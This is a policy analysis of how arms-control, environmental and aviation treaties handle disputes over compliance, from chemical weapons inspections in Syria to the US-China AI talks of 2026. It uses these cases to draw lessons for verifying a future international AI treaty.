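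Supporters of the green light reasonably worried that a rival could use inspections to harass a state or look at its secrets. Some governments also opposed requests based on national technical means (a state's own methods of monitoring others, such as satellites), because they expected the few countries with the best technology to use it selectively. The United States insisted on allowing such evidence, and the final text allows it.

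The chemical treaty protects the accused state mainly after the inspectors arrive. According to Trapp, the state can delay access to the site for up to 120 hours after it receives the notification, and can limit what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Such a delay would be riskier in an AI treaty, because an operator could erase a data centre's logs in minutes, whereas chemical residues may well survive five days of cleaning. An AI treaty that copied the delay would therefore need to require the state to preserve its records from the moment of notification. It could also combine the chemical treaty's voting rule with the test ban treaty's harsher penalties for abuse, which would make inspections hard to block but discourage governments from requesting them without good reason.

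Blaming a state is harder than inspecting it. After the inspectors report, the Executive Council considers whether the accused state broke the treaty. Decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, so 14 members can prevent a finding by abstaining. The treaty is vague about who ultimately decides whether a state has complied. Trapp recalls that some negotiators wanted each party to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide, and he infers from the voting rules that the Council has that power.

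### Why no party has requested a challenge inspection

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, despite many accusations of violations. In the treaty's first five years, for example, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it.

One explanation is that governments preferred to settle problems quietly. For about 15 years the Executive Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus, and the OPCW avoided the term "non-compliance" where it could. Trapp credits this approach with some successes. When it became clear that the United States and Russia, among others, would not destroy their chemical weapons by the final deadline of April 2012, the Conference required them to set a completion date and report regularly on their progress. The decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both in the preamble. But these governments admitted that they were late, so inspectors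 had nothing to uncover. The preference for quiet diplomacy is a weaker explanation when the accused state denies the allegation.

Another explanation is that governments feared a failed inspection. Trapp thinks they considered a request over Syria too politically risky, and adds that a badly conducted inspection could have damaged the mechanism itself. An inspection that found nothing would also seem to clear the accused state, even if that state had used the five days to remove the evidence.

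Requesting an inspection also carries risks for the accusing state, even before the inspectors set out. The state must provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which might expose its intelligence sources. It probably also expects the accused state to request an inspection in return.

The voting rule can't explain why parties haven't requested inspections. In September 2013 the Executive Council instructed the Secretariat to inspect any site that a party identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council had no power to stop these inspections, and still no party asked for one.

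Fear of the consequences therefore best explains why no government requested a challenge inspection in Syria, especially since governments had a less confrontational way to send investigators there. The fear may have grown with time, because the first request will now be a major diplomatic event whatever the inspectors find. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes a request over the 2018 attack on Douma as "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged governments to establish a precedent. An AI treaty could try to avoid the problem by giving every party a small annual quota of challenge inspections and expecting it to use them, so that a request would not amount to an accusation.

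### Syria and the mission that could not name culprits

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of Western military strikes, after a sarin attack that August on Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN eliminated Syria's declared stockpile in about a year. But in 2014 reports emerged of new attacks with toxic chemicals, and the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission with the Syrian government's consent.

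The mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to determine who. The International Peace Institute (2017) points out that this limit did not apply to every OPCW investigation. Under Article IX, inspectors would have examined whether a state party had used the weapons. The limit therefore came from the arrangement with Syria, which was unlikely to accept investigators who might accuse it.

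Investigators got into the country quickly because Syria consented, but Trapp describes drawbacks to relying on consent. The parties had never negotiated the mission's terms of reference, which depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. They also hadn't agreed on a standard of proof, which made the conclusions easier to attack.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify the "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" responsible. Russia voted for it, and the UN and the OPCW ran it together. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with sulfur mustard. In October 2017 they also blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

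Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed several attempts to extend the investigators' mandate, which ended in November 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted neither of the two decisions proposed in response to the investigators' last report. One, from Iran and Russia, questioned the findings, and the other, from Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, blamed Syria.

The Fact-Finding Mission left blame to others, but this did not protect it from political attack. When it reported on Douma in 2019, Russia and Syria disputed its choice of laboratories and witnesses, and the evidence that the gas cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. The aircraft evidence was hard to separate from the question of blame because the rebels had no air force, so anyone who accepted it could tell roughly who was responsible.

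Findings of fact might be easier to separate from findings of blame in some AI cases. If a foreign company had rented the chips for a forbidden training run through an intermediary, inspectors could confirm the run without knowing who had ordered it. But if the run took place in a military data centre, inspectors would know from the location who was responsible.

### The team that can name them

After the Salisbury attack, and with no UN body left to assign blame to a state for chemical attacks, Britain campaigned for the OPCW to do it. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Director-General could also offer technical expertise to any party that was trying to identify the culprits of an attack on its own territory. The decision led to the Investigation and Identification Team, whose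 main findings are:

- In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and chlorine on the town's hospital on 25 March.
- In April 2021 it blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018.
- In January 2023 it blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack of April 2018, which killed 43 people.
- In February 2024 it blamed Islamic State for a sulfur mustard attack on Marea in September 2015.

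The first report was also the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

The team's findings are advisory. Trapp stresses that its mandate is to gather information, and that the political bodies decide who is responsible and what follows. But the Secretariat can also pass the team's evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases over Syria and shares files with national prosecutors. The team's work could then help to convict individuals even if governments in The Hague ignore its findings.

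### Suspension under Article XII

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the treaty's penalties. If a state fails to correct a problem by the date the Executive Council set, the Conference can, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights under the treaty. If a prohibited activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures to the parties, such as trade restrictions, but governments are free to ignore the recommendation. In cases "of particular gravity", the Conference must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

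Governments first used Article XII after the Ltamenah report. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare, among other things, where it had produced and stored the weapons used in Ltamenah. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold any office in either body. It kept all its duties, including accepting inspections.

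The penalty came just over four years after the attacks and deprived Syria of little of practical value. The suspension was to last until Syria had done what the Council asked. It was still in force when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, so the new authorities inherited a penalty for attacks by the forces they had fought.

According to War on the Rocks, the treaty's negotiators intended the most serious cases to go to the UN Security Council for corrective measures. As with Iran, a permanent member can block those measures, and Russia had already used its veto to end the joint investigation.

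### Whether the 2018 vote changed the treaty

Russia and several other governments objected that the June 2018 decision effectively amended the convention, which would have required a different vote. When the Conference can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, it can decide by two thirds of the votes cast, and this decision received 82 of 106, or 77%. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it, so if the decision was really an amendment, Russia's vote alone should have stopped it.

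The objectors also claimed that the new team would intrude on the powers of the Security Council. That November, they tried to reverse the decision through a draft by China and Russia on the OPCW's "integrity". The Conference rejected the draft by 82 votes to 30, then voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included money for the team.

Supporters reply that the Conference already had the power to oversee the treaty and promote its purpose, and that the new team only collects information for governments to judge. Two articles support their argument. Under Article IX, the Council considers whether a state has broken the treaty, and under Article XII, the Conference sends its "conclusions" to the UN in grave cases. The Conference could hardly reach useful conclusions about a chemical attack without considering who was responsible. Trapp regards the decision as legally binding.

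The supporters have the better legal argument, but the objection has some political force. Governments that had accepted one set of investigators found that a majority could create another, with a wider mandate, over their opposition. The United States or China might refuse to join an AI treaty that left this possible, so its drafters should state in the text whether inspectors may name a culprit.

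The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on settling disputes, *Article XIV*, could have provided an independent answer. Parties that disagree about the treaty must consult one another, and the Executive Council may offer its good offices or recommend a time limit for any procedure they agree on. The parties can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but only by mutual consent. They can't use Article XIV to hold up an inspection or a penalty, because it doesn't affect the articles that govern those. *Article XI* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies copies parts of Article XIV.

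The Conference or the Executive Council can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. Such an opinion would suit the legal question of whether the 2018 decision amended the treaty, but neither body has asked for one. The majority had already won the vote and had no reason to risk losing in court, while Russia and its allies lacked the votes to make a request.

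## Two-country arms control commissions and the US–China AI talks

In their nuclear arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) never let an outsider decide whether one of them had cheated. A suspicious government relied on its own intelligence, raised the matter in a confidential commission made up only of the two parties, and could leave the treaty if the answer didn't satisfy it. The United States and China would probably accept this design for AI more readily than any other, because it gives no role to outsiders. But of the three major disputes below, only one ended with the accused government giving way, after six years.

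### How a consultative commission works

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each side's defences against ballistic missiles. Article XII allowed each side to monitor the other with national technical means, such as satellites, and barred both from interfering with these or deliberately concealing things from them.

Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, where either government could raise a question about compliance. Each government sent a commissioner and a deputy, who met their counterparts at least twice a year and could publish the proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. The commission had no neutral chair and no vote, so the accused government could block any finding against it. As a last resort, Article XV let either government leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests",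 and nobody could review that decision.

The privacy let a government stop doing something without admitting that it had been wrong. In 1975 the United States asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which the treaty forbade. The activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet Union complained that covers over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and in 1977 the United States reduced the size of the covers by about half. Neither government had much at stake in these cases.

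### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

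The United States raised the radar in the commission that year. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted anywhere. The two governments therefore agreed on the radar's location and orientation but disagreed about its purpose. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it called the radar a violation without qualification.

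In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up modernising its early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow also considered violations. Washington refused. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the unfinished site, and the following month it halted construction. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US Secretary of State, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions, and on 23 October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it was an open violation of the treaty. The radar was dismantled in the early 1990s.

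The commission gave the United States a place to raise its accusation and obliged the Soviet Union to commit to an explanation, which became steadily harder to defend. But politicians settled the dispute outside the commission. The United States had said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the treaty more than the radar.

### The 9M729 missile

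The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It allowed inspections only until 2001. After that, each side depended on its own intelligence and on the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either party asked.

The United States first raised its suspicions about a banned cruise missile with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. The commission did not meet until November 2016, its first meeting in 13 years, and met again in December 2017. Russia denied breaking the treaty and for years claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States publicly identified it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty.

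The American case depended on test flights. In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 km, and that the two sets of tests together gave it a ground-launched missile of the banned range.

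In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow and said the missile had a range of 480 km. American officials reasonably stayed away, since nobody can determine a missile's range from the outside of its canister. Russia also had complaints, mainly that an American missile-defence site in Romania used launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles.

NATO's members endorsed the American accusation in December 2018. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty would have banned.

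The commission achieved almost nothing in this dispute, even though the Americans were probably right about the missile. The American withdrawal hurt Russia only by freeing the United States from the same limits, and it also left Russia free to deploy the 9M729 openly.

### New START

New START, in force from February 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled many technical matters but never resolved Russia's complaint that inspectors could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launchers.

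Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume them, Russia barred inspectors from its sites, saying that sanctions made it harder for its own inspectors to travel. The commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet.

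President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START, and linked the decision to Western support for Ukraine. The treaty has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. No third party had the authority to decide whether it was valid. Russia promised to still keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding some of its own data and notifications.

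Without inspections, the Americans lost confidence in the warhead count. They later assessed that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but couldn't be sure. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. When Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

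### Why only the radar came down

Both sides could see the Krasnoyarsk radar, and its location and orientation were themselves the breach. Only those who had tracked the 9M729 missile's tests could know its range, and the United States was slow to reveal what it knew because it feared exposing how it knew. In the New START dispute, everyone knew that Russia had turned inspectors away. Russia's quarrel was over the war in Ukraine, which a commission on warhead counts had no power to settle.

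The accused government's aims mattered even more. In 1989 the Soviet Union wanted better relations and gave up an unfinished radar to get them. In 2019 Russia had already deployed a missile it valued, and by 2023 it saw little to gain from pleasing Washington. A commission works when both governments want the treaty to survive, but it has no way to make them want that.

Satellite images can show a new data centre, as they showed the radar, and help estimate its power supply. They can't show how many operations went into one training run, which is what a cap on AI training would require inspectors to know. A government accused of exceeding the cap could invite journalists to see its chips, but the visit would reveal little about whether it had complied, just as the Russian missile display revealed little to its visitors.

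Withdrawing from the treaty would be as poor a remedy as letting the complainant exceed the cap too, because both governments could then train larger models. The threat to withdraw may still deter a breach while both governments value the treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have no AI treaty, so they have no commission to hear complaints about one. They held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

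Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". The first session took place in September under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

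At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Neither announcement's sentence about the channel defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or covers the case where a government stays silent.

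The channel could still be useful. If an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick warning might prevent the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But if American officials discovered that Beijing had known about such an attack for a week without warning them, they could complain through the same channel, and Beijing could reply that it had not considered the event an incident.

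On 10 November 2026, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides "are establishing", according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

### An understanding that nobody wrote down

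Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he also said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that chose and struck its own target in a minor clash at sea would break the first version but arguably comply with the second.

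Xinhua's account doesn't settle which version is right. The passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) has Xi calling for AI to remain "under human control" but doesn't mention military decisions. No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

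Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ found no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. A consultative commission could do little with promises this vague, whereas the ABM Treaty specified where a radar could be located and which way it could face.

### A forum modelled on the maritime talks

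Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum. Their paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The forum would have four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents
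- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce this structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Officers held maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while their presidents were in Shenzhen, and reviewed how the two militaries had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air over the year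 (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

The maritime talks have a less reassuring history on disputes. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the two sides held a special meeting under the agreement but never agreed on who was to blame. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024. Russia's refusal to attend the New START commission also began in 2022 and, like China's cancellation, had little to do with the work of the body itself.

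An AI forum attached to the trade talks would be vulnerable in the same way. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The meeting went ahead, but a government may someday skip an AI safety session because of a new export rule.

Even if the meetings continued, the forum could not rule on a verification dispute. Its fourth function comes closest, since a joint review might at least establish what an AI system did. But both governments would have to accept any conclusion, and the accused government would control most of the evidence. The first function may be more useful, because shared definitions would make it harder for a government to claim later that an event didn't count as an incident.

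Research on verification is proceeding separately. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three approaches to checking those claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledges that some of the methods are much less mature than others. The abstract does not address what should happen when a check is inconclusive or the two governments interpret the result differently.

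Checkable claims would still prevent some disputes, since a promise about a named data centre or a fixed number of chips gives the parties less to argue about than a promise of human control. Yet the INF Treaty set a specific range limit, and the United States and Russia still argued for six years over whether the 9M729 missile exceeded it.

### How much the talks should attempt

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the US think tank Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two countries should avoid arms control altogether. They want officials to exchange technical knowledge about a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They also argue that neither side should make its conduct depend on the other's, and that the talks "should not aim at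 a binding treaty, or even shared norms" in the near term.

They take the idea partly from Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), which calls it "AI safety in parallel". They give the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their example of what it could produce. Biden and Xi each thought that keeping humans in control of these weapons was wise for their own country, and negotiated only over when and how to announce it. An arrangement like this hardly needs a dispute procedure, because neither government promises the other anything in return.

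Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, thinks the talks should lead to some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before releasing a system. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the two governments write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go furthest, with a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict AI training.

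The best argument for a modest arrangement is that neither government is ready for a larger one. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. Asia Society's briefing describes a similar, lasting split within each government between the people who can test advanced models and the people with authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary arrangements with their developers but has no power over their release. If China accused an American company of breaking a shared testing rule, it isn't clear who in the US government could answer.

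Parallel action suits precautions that each country would take anyway, such as protecting its own power grid from AI-assisted attacks. But a government that obeys a cap on training compute may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so neither country would accept a cap just because the other had announced a similar policy. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, and a way to raise doubts before giving up on the arrangement.

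MacCarthy and Schonander are therefore probably right about the first year or two of talks, but their approach would not be enough for a treaty with a cap. They do allow for a modest promise to contact the other side when something urgent happens between meetings, which would help later. The two governments could add a deadline for answering questions about an incident, like the 10 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither would have to accept a limit on its AI development, and both would get some practice at handling a complaint before they had to argue about a hidden training run.

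## Ozone and climate compliance committees, and the aviation council's MH17 ruling

In a consultative commission, the accused government can block any finding against it. The ozone and climate treaties instead have standing committees that can examine a party's record even if it objects, though most of them can only advise. The civil aviation treaty lets a council of governments decide disputes, and in 2025 that council ruled against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17.

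### How an ozone case begins

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each party reports every year how much it produced, imported and exported. A case under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, which the parties adopted in 1992 and revised in 1998, can start in three ways:

- Another party can send its doubts and supporting information to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The accused party normally has three months to reply.
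- The Secretariat can raise a possible breach itself, and take it further if the party doesn't clear it up within three months.
- A party can report itself if it concludes that it can't comply despite its best efforts.

Governments have rarely or never used their right to accuse one another. Most cases start from the annual figures they report. An AI treaty could work the same way. Its staff could routinely open a case when a country's declared training runs didn't account for its declared chips, without a rival government having to make an accusation.

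Each case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which looks for an "amicable solution" and sends recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties. A government involved in the case can't help write or adopt the recommendations, even if it sits on the committee. The committee's findings are advisory, and the Meeting decides what to do. It can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's treaty rights, including trade rights.

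The procedure gets much of its force from trade restrictions. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, so a government that left would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries also receive money from a special fund to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals, and they would not want to risk losing it.

### Russia's late phase-out

Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. In 1995 Russia and several other eastern European countries warned that they would have difficulty meeting the deadline. The committee treated Russia's statement as a formal report of its own non-compliance, although Russia had not submitted one.

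That December the parties adopted a decision, over Russia's objection, that made further international aid depend on Russia's progress and on proper reporting. It also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, largely to other former Soviet states.

Russia reported that it consumed about 12,300 tonnes of CFCs and related chemicals in 1996, weighted by how much damage each does to ozone. None of this was for an exempted use, so the permitted amount was zero. In 1998 the parties declared Russia in non-compliance and set out a timetable. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, provided about $60 million to help Russian industry move away from these chemicals, and a group of donor governments pledged roughly $19 million more through the World Bank to close the factories that made them. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late.

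An advisory committee thus helped to close an entire industry in a large and reluctant country. The effects of the export limits and the aid are hard to separate, but Russia wanted both the aid and the markets, and the other parties controlled them. Russia also admitted the breach, had substitutes available, and gained no military advantage from making refrigerants. A government with a secret AI programme would probably be much less willing to give it up.

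Annual reports also contain only what governments choose to report. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, though official production figures had given no sign of it. The following year researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Air samples provided an independent check on the official figures. Nobody has such a check for AI, because a training run leaves no chemical trace for a foreign laboratory to measure.

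### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Each country received allowances for a fixed number of tonnes and could trade them. The treaty's compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which could impose penalties. The parties elected ten members to each branch to serve as individuals rather than as delegates.

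Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports and could refer a problem to the committee. A party could also raise a question about itself or another party. South Africa tried this in 2006 on behalf of the developing countries, complaining that 15 countries had filed reports late. The committee's facilitative branch couldn't agree whether to proceed.

The enforcement branch had firmer rules. If a country emitted more than its allowances covered, the branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowances for the next period for every tonne of excess. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it couldn't sell allowances in the meantime. It could appeal to the full meeting of the parties, but only on the ground that it had been denied due process. Overturning the decision required a three-quarters majority.

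Greece was the first country to face a penalty. Reviewers doubted that it could maintain its system for estimating emissions after it transferred the work to a new institution. In April 2008 the enforcement branch declared Greece in non-compliance and suspended it from emissions trading. Greece repaired the system and regained its right to trade that November.

The Greek case concerned record-keeping, and nobody had to prove that Greece had exceeded its emissions cap. This may be the most useful part of Kyoto for an AI treaty. Such a treaty could suspend some benefit when a data centre's records were unusable and restore it once the operator had fixed them.

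Canada showed how a country could avoid the heavier penalty by leaving the treaty before anyone could compare its emissions for the whole period with its allowances. Its cap was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but its 2009 emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government gave a year's notice, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would have cost about C$14 billion, mostly to buy allowances from other countries.

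A country could also avoid the penalty without withdrawing from the treaty. The penalty reduced a country's allowances for the next period, but each country first had to agree to a cap for that period. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused a second cap, so they had no allowances from which a penalty could be deducted.

The penalties' legal force was also uncertain. Under Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol, the parties could adopt a procedure with binding consequences only by amending the treaty. They set up the committee by an ordinary decision and never adopted such an amendment, so a government could have argued that the enforcement branch's decisions didn't bind it. This mattered little for Greece, because the other parties could keep it out of the trading system whatever the decision's legal status. But a deduction from future allowances had no practical effect unless the country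 cooperated.

### Whether Paris gave up force to gain members

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target. Article 15 creates a committee of 12 experts that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under rules the parties agreed in 2018, a country can bring its own difficulties to the committee. The committee must also open a case if a country fails to submit a target or a required report. It can then publish a finding that the document is missing and recommend an action plan. It can't judge whether a target is ambitious enough, and no party can bring a case against another.

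Far more countries took on targets under Paris than under Kyoto. Kyoto's first period capped the emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, while nearly every party to Paris has submitted a target, including China and India. Many people say governments gave up enforcement to get more countries to join, but Kyoto already had 192 parties, counting the EU, and Paris has had about 195 at most.

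The weak committee doesn't explain much of that change, because governments gave up binding targets at the same time. In July 1997, years before governments agreed on Kyoto's penalties, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy. In Paris, American negotiators objected to the duty itself. They insisted at the last moment on replacing "shall" with "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a binding target would probably have required the Senate's consent.

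The Paris Agreement's lack of penalties also did not keep the United States in. It left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The claim that the agreement gained members by giving up enforcement is therefore only partly right. Countries joined mainly because they could choose their own targets, and an AI treaty could hardly let them choose their own compute caps.

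### A council of governments that can rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air travel. Its Council is a political and technical body that sets aviation standards and oversees the agency's work. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the Council also decides any disagreement about the convention that the governments concerned can't settle by negotiation. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces the rules:

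- Any state concerned in the disagreement can apply, and the other side's consent isn't needed.
- A Council member can't vote in a dispute to which it is a party.
- The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), or to arbitrators if both sides agree. It has 60 days from the day it receives notice of the decision.
- An appeal suspends the Council's decision, except that a decision on whether an airline is complying with the convention normally stays in effect.
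- The decision on appeal is "final and binding". If a state then defaults, ICAO's Assembly must suspend its vote.

The Council spent most of its history avoiding rulings. In 1969, for example, it indefinitely postponed a British complaint about Spanish airspace restrictions near Gibraltar, at the request of both governments. The MH17 decision was its first on the merits of a dispute.

An earlier case established that a government can't avoid the Council's jurisdiction by saying that the real dispute is about something else. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. When Qatar complained, they argued that the dispute was really about Qatar's breach of other agreements, and that their restrictions were lawful countermeasures. The Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment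 of 14 July 2020* (2020) records that the Court unanimously dismissed their appeal. The Court held that neither a wider political dispute nor the prospect of a defence based on other law removes the Council's jurisdiction. A government accused of breaking an AI treaty would very likely try the same argument, since it could connect almost any training run to a larger rivalry.

### The MH17 case

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. All 298 people on board died. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands applied to the ICAO Council, alleging that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council upheld its jurisdiction a year later, according to the Australian Government's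 *ICAO Council decision on jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* (2023).

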